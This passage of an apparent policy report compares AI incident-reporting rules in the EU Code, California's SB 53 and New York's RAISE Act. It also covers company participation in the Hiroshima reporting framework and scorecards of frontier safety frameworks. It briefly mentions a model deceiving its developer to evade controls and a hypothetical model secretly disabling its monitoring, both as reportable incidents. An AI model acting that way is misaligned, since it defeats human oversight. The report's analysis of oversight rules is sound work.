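| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | Same | 5 days | Same |
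| EU Code | A death | Same | 10 days | Same |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | Same | 15 days | Same |
| SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | On discovery |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A "critical safety incident" | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | When the company determines that one occurred, or has reason to believe so |
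| SB 53 and RAISE Act | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours | On discovery |

The two states define a critical safety incident in the same way, as any of four events. The first three are death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes. The fourth, which requires no injury, occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

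Suppose the company with the vulnerability-finding model has signed the EU Code. At noon on a Monday in January 2027, it discovers that someone has copied the model's weights. The EU's five-day reporting period begins. Neither state requires a report yet, because nobody has been hurt. At noon on Wednesday, the company learns that the thieves have used the model to disable hospital systems in France and New York, injuring one patient and putting others in immediate danger.

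The firm now has until noon on Thursday to alert a suitable authority. It must report to the AI Office by noon on Friday if the disruption to the hospitals may be irreversible. Otherwise, that report is due on Saturday, when the five-day limit for reporting the theft ends. New York's deadline is also noon on Saturday, and California's is the Thursday of the second week after the attack.

The company could meet all four texts with one procedure:

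1. Record the time of the first credible sign of trouble and treat it as the start of every clock. New York's law makes this wise because, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* quotes, its clock can start with "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief". A company therefore cannot gain time by investigating slowly.
2. Within a few hours, check the event against a combined list of triggers, including danger to life, theft of weights, damage to infrastructure, deception by a model and breaches of fundamental rights.
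3. If anyone is in immediate danger, alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.
4. Within 48 hours, send a first report to the AI Office, New York and California, as far as each one's triggers apply. It should give the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model's part in them, the company's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. For California, it should add why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use.
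5. Update the AI Office at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and send a final report with the root cause within 60 days of its resolution. Send the states any corrections.
6. Once it is safe, share the lessons with other developers and researchers, as action 4 of the Hiroshima Code suggests. Keep the file for at least five years.

The 48-hour limit comes from the EU's shortest deadline, and it also meets New York's 72-hour deadline. California would get its report almost two weeks early. Some lawyers would rather wait to send California a fuller account, but New York would already have the report, and giving regulators different accounts could cause more trouble than giving them an incomplete one. All three sets of rules allow incomplete reports. Both states accept amendments, and under the EU Code a company notes what it does not yet know.

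The combined list of reporting triggers is as important as the deadline, because a company that used only one text's definition would miss some incidents. If a chatbot contributed to one user's death, the EU Code would call for a report within ten days. The state laws probably would not require one unless the company had lost control of the model or someone had stolen it. An incident in which a model secretly disabled its monitoring could be reportable in California even if it caused no harm, but the EU's deadlines might not apply.

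OpenAI's procedure is similar. Its response plan defines an AI safety incident broadly for internal use, and staff then check whether any law or voluntary commitment calls for reporting the incident outside the company. OpenAI promises to meet each law's deadline but does not apply the shortest one across all the laws.

The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *EU AI Act GPAI model obligations in force*, noted that the EU Code left the criteria for reporting serious incidents unclear. The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025). A template makes reports more consistent, but staff still have to decide, for example, whether a two-day hospital failure was "irreversible".

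### Who accepted the EU Code of Practice

Companies can also reduce the work by declining to sign a code. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the EU Code's safety chapter, and say that Meta declined. Amazon, Cohere, IBM, Microsoft and Mistral AI also signed the Code in 2025.

Anthropic wrote that the Code advanced transparency, safety and accountability, and that flexible safety standards could coexist with innovation. Anthropic already had a detailed safety policy, so signing was probably less of a burden than it would have been for many rivals. Google also signed, but Kent Walker, its head of global affairs, warned that departures from EU copyright law, slow approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe.

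xAI signed only the safety chapter. It supported that part but called the copyright provisions an overreach and objected that other requirements would harm innovation.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The complaint about going beyond the Act has some basis, but the one about legal uncertainty is weaker, because a company that does not sign knows less about what the Commission will accept.

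According to METR, Meta's framework in December 2025 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. If Meta compared its measures with the Code, it would have to explain how it handles two risks missing from that list, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

### What companies cannot harmonise

Some differences in definition are easy to manage. For example, the EU's threshold for training compute is lower than California's and New York's, so a company can test every model above the EU's threshold. Combining wording from different laws is riskier. OpenAI's definition mentions more than 50 fatalities, while SB 53 also counts serious injuries. OpenAI probably covers injuries too, because it adopts California's whole definition elsewhere, but a hurried employee might read only the shorter version.

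Copyright is more difficult because a company cannot easily remove a book from a model after training. Japanese law generally allows companies to train on copyrighted works without permission, while EU law lets owners opt out. A local annex would help little unless the company trained a separate model for Europe. A company with a single model can follow the stricter rule everywhere and lose some data, or accept a legal risk in the EU. Anthropic writes that its crawler follows the standard signals website owners use to state their preferences. This approach works better for future collection than for works a company has already copied.

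Governments can also make demands that conflict directly. Signers of the EU Code should give the AI Office unredacted model reports, except where national security laws require redactions, an exception evidently written in case a company's home government objected. Conflicts could still arise. If an American order to keep foreign nationals away from an advanced model also covered outside testers, a company might be unable to give European evaluators the access they need. A crosswalk could not reconcile these demands, so the company would have to disobey one government or keep the model out of one market.

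American law may also change again. Davis Wright Tremaine regards SB 53 and the RAISE Act as prime targets for a federal effort to challenge state AI laws. If that effort succeeded, a company that had built its controls only for California might abandon some of them, but one that had also signed the EU Code would still need to do most of the same work.

### The burden on small firms

Few small companies face the full set of rules, because training a frontier model is extremely expensive and both state laws reserve their heaviest duties for large developers. The EU Code lets smaller companies assign risk oversight to one board member, while a large company would normally need a committee or an independent body.

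The voluntary codes can still take up a lot of a small firm's time. Ema and her co-authors divide the development of AI governance into seven phases and advise companies to reach the fourth or fifth before they report. Their method involves several departments and rounds of approval, and in a firm of eight people the same two employees may have to handle every step. They suggest that small firms concentrate on the essential questions and admit what they have not yet done.

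A Canadian government toolkit, summarised by the Japanese ministry, identifies actions 1, 2 and 10 of the Hiroshima Code as especially hard for small firms that use AI systems to apply. These actions cover risk assessment, monitoring after release and technical standards. On standards, the toolkit suggests choosing suppliers whose products already conform to them. The advice is sensible, but it makes the small firm dependent on its supplier's paperwork. A clinic that buys a chatbot cannot run its own tests for rare failures, and it cannot learn from a certificate or a page of links how often the chatbot gives dangerous advice.

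### Does overlap raise standards or lower them?

The documents themselves are the strongest evidence of convergence, since OpenAI and apparently Anthropic each use one framework for both California and the EU. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that any developer can copy, draws mainly on the EU Code and then on existing company policies. Anthropic (2026) has proposed a federal framework that combines the EU's figure of 10^25 operations with California's definition of catastrophic risk. A company that must obey several laws has a practical reason to build its system around the strictest, because it cannot choose to follow only the weakest.

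Companies' frameworks have converged more in the topics they cover than in how strict they are. METR found that all twelve frameworks it studied covered safeguards, accountability and future updates, but only nine set capability thresholds and only eight had conditions for halting development. Companies still choose which voluntary texts to sign, as Meta and xAI did, and which promises to put in a document that a state can enforce.

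Governments can also converge on a weaker text. New York's original RAISE bill barred developers from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. In March 2026 the state replaced that version with one modelled on California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says that the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's list of obligations under the new version does not include the ban on release.

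New York kept its stricter deadline for reporting incidents, so companies must report them sooner. But they have one less framework to write, and they avoided a rule that could have stopped a release. That rule would have mattered far more than the deadline to a developer about to sell a dangerous model.

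## What interviews and surveys say about firms' motives and internal changes

Companies spend staff time writing Hiroshima reports, but the reports contain little about why companies write them or whether the work changes anything internally. Two groups of researchers have asked about this, one at Japanese universities and one at the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology.

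### The Tokyo interviews

For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) approached all 19 organisations that had filed reports by the end of April 2025. Eleven agreed to an online interview of 30 to 45 minutes, seven of them Japanese (Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank) and four American (Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce). The researchers usually spoke to the one or two people who had written the report, and promised them anonymity. In June, most of the interviewees met officials and academics in Tokyo under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

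The sample is unrepresentative. It includes every Japanese company that had filed, but none of the six organisations from outside Japan and the United States, and none of the five filers with fewer than 250 employees. It may also leave out less enthusiastic filers, since nine of the eleven companies interviewed had filed a second report by the end of November 2026, compared with five of the other eight.

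Some sessions included several companies, and few people would describe their employer's weaknesses in front of a competitor. The researchers also want the framework to succeed. They proposed a publicity campaign and an annual "HAIP Summit" in Hiroshima, and Ema has advised the Japanese government on its AI policy. The researchers still recorded many complaints, which are probably the study's most reliable findings because nobody involved had much reason to invent them.

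### Whom the companies were writing for

Companies had five audiences in mind but differed on which mattered most. Several later explained their reasons under their own names, at a November 2025 event covered in the University of Tokyo's *Building Trust through AI Governance and Transparency* and in the handbook by Ema and colleagues.

| Audience | What companies hoped to gain | One company's account |
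|---|---|---|
| International bodies | Recognition for following global norms | NTT helped design the framework and became known for its work on AI risk |
| Governments and regulators | Trust, and influence over future rules | NEC wanted industry's views included from the design stage |
| Business customers and partners | Easier purchasing decisions and clearer contracts | Preferred Networks' sales staff now have material to show clients |
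| The general public, including shareholders and job-seekers | A better reputation | SoftBank says it is better known as a "responsible AI company" |
| Their own staff | A shared understanding of AI governance | Rakuten's departments agreed on what the company does with AI |

NEC's account fits the theory that companies join voluntary schemes partly to shape later law. Its representative expected the OECD discussions to match future Japanese policy. None of the eight speakers said they hoped to prevent regulation, but officials from the Cabinet Office and the communications ministry had just opened the event, so a speaker with that motive would have been unlikely to mention it.

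A little evidence suggests that outsiders noticed the report. NTT said it had received more enquiries from institutional investors and more requests for advice from global companies. But it linked these to its talks and other publicity, so the report itself may have contributed little.

### What changed inside the companies

Many interviewees valued the work of preparing the report as well as the published result. Some only had to rearrange public information, but others had to collect new data or write down practices that nobody had documented. According to slides by Ema and colleagues, staff at Japanese companies had to persuade other departments that transparency mattered, and the deadline clashed with the end of the financial year in March.

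The November speakers gave more detail. At Fujitsu, one employee coordinated the research, ethics, quality, security and overseas offices, which disagreed about what was important. Rakuten found that it could adapt many of its existing IT controls to AI. Naohiro Furukawa, who had run AI governance alone at the Japanese firm ABEJA since 2020, said the questions made him notice things he had overlooked. In the handbook, SoftBank claims the most concrete changes: better ethics training and refined rules for using generative AI.

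Most of these benefits concern what staff know and how departments communicate. They could lead to safer products, since a company would struggle to manage a risk that no department thinks it is responsible for. But none of the companies described a test it had added or a release it had delayed because of the questionnaire. Answering the questionnaire doesn't guarantee much reflection either. KDDI, for example, had a chatbot draft its answers.

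Even the modest changes these companies claim are hard to attribute to the framework. Japan passed its AI Promotion Act while they were taking part, and generative AI was spreading through their businesses, so they might have reorganised anyway. No study compares them with similar companies that did not report. The thirty or so organisations that pledged to file under version 2.0 but have not done so are now a good comparison group. Researchers could ask both groups what they had changed over the same period.

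Companies' later actions are also a useful check on their statements. SoftBank and Preferred Networks praised the scheme in the handbook and pledged to file again, but neither had done so by the end of November 2026. Most of the other companies that praised it did file again, which suggests that they found it worth the trouble, or at least did not want to be seen dropping out.

### What confused them

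Many interviewees found the purpose of some questions unclear. They did not know whether to describe a particular model or company-wide policy, how much detail to give, or which role to answer for if they both built and used AI. Companies that sell to other businesses had documents for their clients but little practice in writing for the public. Furukawa struggled with the terms "tier" and "unreasonable risk".

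Some interviewees saw an advantage in this vagueness. The loose definition of an advanced AI system allowed companies that work with small language models or AI agents to take part, while a stricter one might have excluded them. Ema and her co-authors suggested that each company state its intended audience at the start of its report. This would explain why two reports differ, but would not make them easier to compare. They also planned a glossary, because words such as "safety" and "quality" meant different things in different reports.

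### The Brookings survey and the companies that stayed out

Bogen and colleagues recruited more broadly and deliberately sought people who knew little about the framework. They advertised a survey on LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels and received 110 responses. This was a convenience sample, made up of whoever answered. The response rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many people saw the invitation. Researchers were the largest group among those who gave their affiliation. The team also interviewed civil society groups, staff at large developers and deployers, and people who had helped design the framework.

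About half of the respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. People on AI governance mailing lists are more likely than most to have heard of it, so awareness among ordinary businesses is probably lower.

Bogen and colleagues also asked organisations that had filed whether filing had helped "incentivize internal changes" to their policies, according to their published questionnaire. This is the most direct question anyone has asked companies about the framework's effects, but the team did not publish a count of the answers. Only 24 organisations had filed, so the count would have been small anyway.

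The survey and interviews are more useful on why others stayed out:

- **Small firms** lacked staff time and knowledge of policy. The open questions made this worse, because someone had to decide what to include before writing anything.
- **Specialist suppliers** could not answer some questions, since information about training data or research was often held by their clients or partners.
- **Deployers** were often unaware of the framework or did not think it was relevant to them.
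- **Some specialist companies** that knew about it thought it was meant for developers of foundation models.

Developers also worried about cost and about duplicating other reporting. Bogen and colleagues recommend telling developers whether policymakers use the reports, which suggests that some doubted anyone in government would read them.

None of these reasons fully explains why large companies that helped write the questionnaire have not completed it. Of the 17 organisations that Ema and colleagues list as involved, eight had still not filed by the end of November 2026: Databricks, DFKI, iGenius, Leonardo, LNE, Meta, Mistral AI and SaferAI. Three of these absences are understandable, because DFKI is a research centre, LNE a testing laboratory and SaferAI a civil society group. But Meta and Mistral AI build large models, knew what the form asked and could easily have afforded to complete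 it. Neither study gives their reasons. They may have seen too little benefit, or preferred not to put some of the answers in writing.

### How much other guidance matters to companies

Broader surveys suggest that companies pay more attention to data protection law and technical standards. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports a survey of organisations that IAPP's *A view from DC* attributes to the consultancy McKinsey. In 2025, 60% of respondents said the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, influenced their responsible AI practices, while 36% said the same of ISO/IEC 42001 and 33% of NIST's risk management framework. Only 12% reported no regulatory influence. The main obstacles to putting responsible AI into practice were gaps in knowledge (59%) and tight budgets (48%), much as the Brookings team heard from small firms.

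Far fewer companies make a public commitment. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026) covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors, and only 13% say they align their AI strategy with a formal governance framework, according to Altiorem's summary. The two results are compatible, because a company can easily tell a surveyor that a standard "influenced" it without inviting the questions that follow a public claim to comply. Companies with AI policies are also probably more willing to answer a survey about them, which would inflate the first set of figures.

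### Why so many of the companies are Japanese

Japanese organisations filed nine of the 25 first-round reports, although their staff had to write in English and win approval from sceptical colleagues. A ministry adviser at the November event called writing in English a considerable burden.

One explanation is the close relationship between Japanese companies and their government. Kyoko Yoshinaga of Keio University, writing for NBR, argues that companies follow official guidelines voluntarily because they fear damage to their reputation, loss of government support or stricter rules later. The government also invites leading companies onto the commissions that write the guidelines, which makes the guidelines awkward for them to ignore. CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains* similarly describes compliance with soft law as part of Japan's business culture, but adds that guidelines often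 fail to reach small and medium-sized firms. The first round fits this account, since NEC and NTT had helped design the framework and eight of the nine Japanese filers were large.

A simpler explanation is that people in Japan worked hard to recruit companies. The communications ministry promoted the scheme and listed participants on its website, and Ema's group wrote a handbook with model answers. ABEJA joined after Ema invited it.

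The second round of reports suggests that recruitment explains participation better than Japanese business culture does. Japanese business culture cannot explain why French reports rose from none to ten during France's G7 presidency, and many of the organisations on the OECD's list of pledges were also French. Japanese companies also filed again at about the same rate as others, with six of the nine doing so compared with ten of the other 16, according to the OECD's public list.

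Holding the G7 presidency is not enough to get a country's companies to report, though. Italy held it in 2024 and has no reports, and the only two Canadian reports during Canada's 2025 presidency came from TELUS and its subsidiary TELUS Digital. A direct government request probably matters more, and Japan's culture may make companies more willing to agree to one. If so, the number of reports from a country mostly reflects its government's effort and is weak evidence of how careful its companies are.

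### Should anyone rank the reports?

At the June 2025 meeting in Tokyo, Ema and her co-authors presented criteria and a sample ranking of the reports. Some participants objected strongly. The researchers came to agree, and now argue that a report should earn "credit for transparency efforts" and that auditors, rating agencies and journalists should avoid simple scores.

Opponents of ranking companies' reports make three main arguments. A ranking could penalise companies for being candid, as participants also told the OECD. It could discourage companies from taking part, since they can avoid a bad score by not filing. It could also encourage them to write for the score. If graders gave points for mentioning outside testers, for example, every report would soon mention them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target.

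Companies also complained that ranking them on a single scale would be unfair because it would ignore differences between their business models (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025, *Transparency and Integrity in HAIP Reporting Framework*, slides for a meeting in Vancouver that July). This objection is narrower than an objection to all rankings, and easier to address.

Bogen and colleagues argue for comparing developers' reports. Without comparison, a developer that spends millions on outside testing gets the same credit as one that copies a paragraph from its website, and the careful developer may reasonably decide that next year's report is not worth the effort. In its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025), issued two months before the Tokyo meeting, Business at OECD welcomed a common format partly because it could make companies' safeguards easier to compare.

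Investors may want comparisons too. One interviewee thought recognition from shareholders and institutional investors would be a powerful incentive to report. ISS-Corporate cites a survey in which 58% of investors wanted companies that use AI heavily to apply a global framework for evaluating risk. An investor with shares in forty companies is unlikely to read a narrative report from each one, and would need a way to see which stand out.

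The Vancouver slides propose checks on honesty as an alternative to rankings. Experts would help companies write accurate reports, authorities and courts would act against deceptive ones, and journalists and civil society would look for false claims. These checks would be valuable, but a truthful report that contains almost no information would pass all of them.

The arguments against ranking are strong against a single overall score but much weaker against comparing similar companies question by question, such as two telecoms operators' answers on incident reporting. Bogen and colleagues suggest letting readers filter reports by company size, role and topic for this purpose. The handbook already advises companies to mark each measure as implemented, in progress or not yet implemented. If the OECD made those labels compulsory, readers could compare companies without ranking them, and a company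 that wanted to hide a gap would have to make a false statement instead of a vague one.

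## How outside researchers grade companies' published commitments

Many companies that filed Hiroshima reports did not want to be ranked. But outside researchers already rank companies on their other published documents, usually with a rubric, a list of criteria with rules for awarding points. They read a company's safety policies, model reports or annual reports, look for text that meets each criterion and add up the points. Because the documents are public, anyone can check a score against the text.

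### The White House commitments

Seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* grades all sixteen on what they had published by the end of 2024.

The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording, such as whether a company limits access to model weights to the staff who need it. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. They counted only evidence the companies had published themselves, not leaks or press reports.

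The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple scored lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%. Early signers also scored higher than late ones, but this largely repeats the Forum result, because all six members signed in the first round. The only other company in that round, Inflection AI, scored 37%.

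These scores are probably the closest thing to a grade for the Hiroshima Code, because the Code closely resembles the White House commitments. The G7 issued it three months after the first companies signed them. Eight of the Code's eleven actions have a close counterpart among the commitments, and some passages, including those on insider threats and on defensive uses of cyber capabilities, are almost identical.

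| White House commitment | Average score | Closest action of the Hiroshima Code |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and provenance | 92% | 7 |
| Public reporting | 64% | 3 |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 8 |
| Information sharing | 53% | 4 |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 1 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | 9 |
| Rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% | 2 |
| Security of model weights | 23% | 6 |

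The White House commitments do not fully match the Code. The provenance commitment covers only sound and images, and none of the eight commitments closely matches the Code's actions on governance policies, technical standards and training data. Companies also signed the White House commitments by name, which gave them more reason to comply. Companies might therefore score lower on the Code itself.

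Companies scored highest on provenance. Half of them did not make models that produce sound or images, and the researchers gave these companies credit because they had nothing to mark. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

Weight security has the lowest average score under either of the paper's two figures, 17% in the summary and 22.9% in the results. The figures differ because the researchers list Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero but give it full marks in their detailed table.

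A score of zero means only that the researchers found no public proof. Companies had promised to publish information under only one commitment, public reporting. Details of how a company guards its weights could also help a thief. Some companies with a zero may have had excellent security, and others built few models that needed guarding. The researchers reply that at least one company satisfied each security indicator, so the others could probably have published more without becoming less secure.

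Companies scored highest on disclosures that also helped them sell their products. All sixteen reported what their models can do, but only five published safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged to share non-public information with the US government, and none earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

Yes-or-no scores also hide large differences in quality. Every company got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because all of them belonged to the same government-run consortium. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

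The researchers judged some companies more strictly than the companies had judged themselves. Salesforce had cited its bug bounty as evidence that it was keeping its commitments, but it got no point because it did not specify that the bounty covered its AI systems. To make such claims easier to check, the researchers propose that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment and state in it whether they did anything they would not have done otherwise.

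### Twelve frontier safety frameworks

SaferAI, a non-profit that later signed the Paris Call, graded a single kind of document in much more detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one as promised at Seoul. It scored each company 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, which fell into four equally important groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process.

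The scores were very low. Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

To meet one criterion, for example, a company has to state the most risk it is willing to accept in each area, either in figures or by describing a scenario. Meta scored 75% because it described the catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI scored 50%. It gave figures for misuse (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but set no limit for loss of control. Google DeepMind scored only 10% because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining those terms and set no limit for misalignment.

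This criterion rewards clear limits, even bad ones, so a company could score well with a reckless policy. For example, the company with the vulnerability-finding model could write that it would accept any cyberattack short of a nationwide power cut, and set equally clear limits for its other risks. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this problem and write that they assess whether companies describe a process, not whether the process is well designed.

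They also gave fewer marks for "we may consider" than for "we will". This mattered most for the duty to halt, the most demanding promise made at Seoul, on which no company scored above 50%. OpenAI promised to halt development of models that reach its most dangerous level, but did not address withdrawing a model already in use. xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks, but only four companies scored 50% on this duty, so several have apparently written a halting rule that would be easy to avoid.

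### Is nuclear power a fair comparison?

SaferAI based its criteria on a proposal that adapts risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It is debatable whether AI companies should have to meet that standard yet.

Regulators and investors may expect a company whose product could cause a catastrophe to be as careful as an airline or a nuclear operator. AI companies may need to be even more careful. Aviation became safer partly because investigators learned from crashes, but it could be too late to learn after an AI-designed pandemic.

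The argument against grading AI companies by the methods of older industries is that those industries developed their methods over decades and can estimate probabilities from records of past failures, which AI companies mostly lack. None of the twelve companies expressed its risk limit as a probability combined with a level of harm, but an invented probability would not have made anyone safer. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark "aspirational" and accept that low scores may be natural in such a new field.

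The objection is fair for criteria that depend on estimating the chance of a catastrophe, but much weaker for others. A company does not need new science to appoint a senior executive for risk, yet the median score for having one was zero. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and none promised not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators. A company could also measure how often testers get past its safeguards and set a maximum rate, but none had clearly done so.

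Comparing companies with each other partly avoids the argument about aviation. A company that copied the best answer to every criterion from its peers would score 54% overall, three times the median, and 75% on governance, where the median is 20%. Companies can hardly call these provisions unrealistic when a competitor has already written each of them. Almost half the marks, however, still require more than the industry has put in writing.

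SaferAI disclosed a conflict of interest, having helped to write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%, ahead of Google DeepMind and Microsoft. SaferAI publishes its reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether it graded G42 too generously. Even if every score was fair, G42's result suggests that good advice on drafting can raise a company's score without changing how the company handles its models.

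The assessment's main weakness is that it grades what companies write in their frameworks without checking whether they follow them. It therefore underrates careful companies that publish little and overrates those that break their promises. xAI, for example, promised in its framework to share evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card. The scores also go out of date quickly, and Anthropic's score is for a version of its framework that the company replaced in February 2026.

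### The Seoul scorecard and the AI Safety Index

The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, graded the sixteen original Seoul signers just after their deadline of 10 February 2025. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. Ten of the sixteen had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment.

A month later, METR listed ten of the same sixteen companies as having published a framework. The two results are compatible because METR counted documents, while the Midas Project judged their contents. For instance, Meta and xAI had both published something, but the Midas Project found that they had left out parts of what they had promised. The grades are one small group's opinion, and a single letter grade does not show which part of the promise a company missed.

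The broadest scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition appeared in July. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. Each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

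Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Two Chinese companies, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and Alibaba Cloud, got a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral AI failed. The weakest area was preparation for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, where no company got above a D+. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the experts also thought that four of the leading companies had weakened earlier promises to pause development, which they called "moving the goalposts".

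The Index has one clear advantage over the other scorecards, which is that it includes models' results on safety benchmarks, so a company cannot earn all of its marks by writing good policies. It also gives some credit for filing a Hiroshima report, signing the EU Code of Practice and making the Seoul commitments. These are only three of the ten indicators in one of the six areas, so they probably have little effect on the final grade. Mistral AI had made the Seoul commitments and signed the EU Code, but it still came last.

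The experts' grades are harder to check than SaferAI's. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a C+ came from seven people who agreed or from a few who disagreed sharply. The institute also has strong views. Axios quotes its chair, Max Tegmark, as saying "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff".

Some of the indicators reflect views on policy as well as safety practice. One is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. A company could take safety seriously and still think a ban would be a mistake. Another new indicator covers military use, which is an important subject, but companies made no promises about it at Seoul.

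### What the largest companies write about AI risk

These scorecards cover only AI companies. In *Unmitigated?*, Alexander Saeri of MIT and seven co-authors asked the simpler question of whether the world's largest listed companies publicly acknowledge any risk from AI.

The researchers took the 100 largest companies by market value in December 2025 and drew another 100 at random from the next 900. In estimates for the top 1,000, each company in the second group counts as nine. The researchers collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, and used a language model to match passages to a list of 24 AI risks. People then checked every result. A company counted as mentioning a risk if it stated even once that the risk exists or is relevant, whether or not it described what it was doing about it.

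Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none of the 24 risks. The researchers estimate that this figure is 62% for the top 1,000, with a plausible range of 54% to 70%. The top 100 most often acknowledged discrimination (41%), followed by weapons and cyberattacks (35%). Only 2% acknowledged misalignment, and none acknowledged that AI could concentrate power in the hands of those who control it.

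The researchers compared these results with a survey of 272 experts on AI risk. Companies were no more likely to acknowledge the risks the experts considered most severe than other risks. This is partly excusable, because a food company has little reason to discuss misalignment in its annual report. It is harder to excuse in companies that build general-purpose AI, which the experts thought had some of the greatest responsibility for addressing the risks. The top 100 included 13 such companies. Eleven of them (85%) acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only two (15%) acknowledged misalignment.

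These 13 companies are a poor sample of the AI industry, so their results are a poor guide to it. They include Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek, which were not publicly traded. OpenAI and Anthropic both address misalignment in their safety frameworks. Adding them would almost double the share of companies that acknowledge misalignment, from two out of 13 (15%) to four out of 15 (27%), though that would still be low.

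The team may also have missed some documents. It emailed 178 companies to ask for corrections, but only 16 replied. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed its design, but did not influence the analysis.

In *Unmitigated?*, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues (2025) looked at a narrower source, the annual 10-K filings that US-listed companies must submit to the securities regulator. They found that companies were increasingly disclosing AI risks, mainly legal and competitive ones. A bank might warn, for example, that customers could sue it over a decision made with AI, or that a rival with better AI could take its business.

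This emphasis is unsurprising, because a company uses its 10-K to tell investors what could hurt the company. The filing is a poor place to look for harm the company could do to others. The increase is also hard to interpret, because companies may have become more open about AI or started to use more of it, and their lawyers may have copied cautious wording from one another. Saeri and his co-authors see the same self-interest in their results, in which companies mostly neglected risks whose harms fall on the public.

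### Where the graders agree

The table compares scores from the Future of Life Institute, Stelling and colleagues, and the paper *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* It includes companies that appear in at least two of the three. The percentages measure different things, so only the companies' rankings can be compared across columns.

| Company | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Safety framework, 2025 | AI Safety Index, mid-2026 |
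|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

Anthropic and OpenAI take the first two places in every column, and the Midas Project also put Anthropic first. Below them, the order depends on what the graders count. Google does better than Meta on the White House commitments and in the Index, which cover research and testing as well as policies. Meta's framework scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind's because it contains more definite promises. Stelling and colleagues note a much wider gap on another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, which gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

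The graders agree that Anthropic and OpenAI are the top two, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because they read many of the same documents. The Future of Life Institute also used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for safety frameworks, though its own experts did the grading. If Anthropic and OpenAI only publish more and write better than other companies, the graders would all overrate them.

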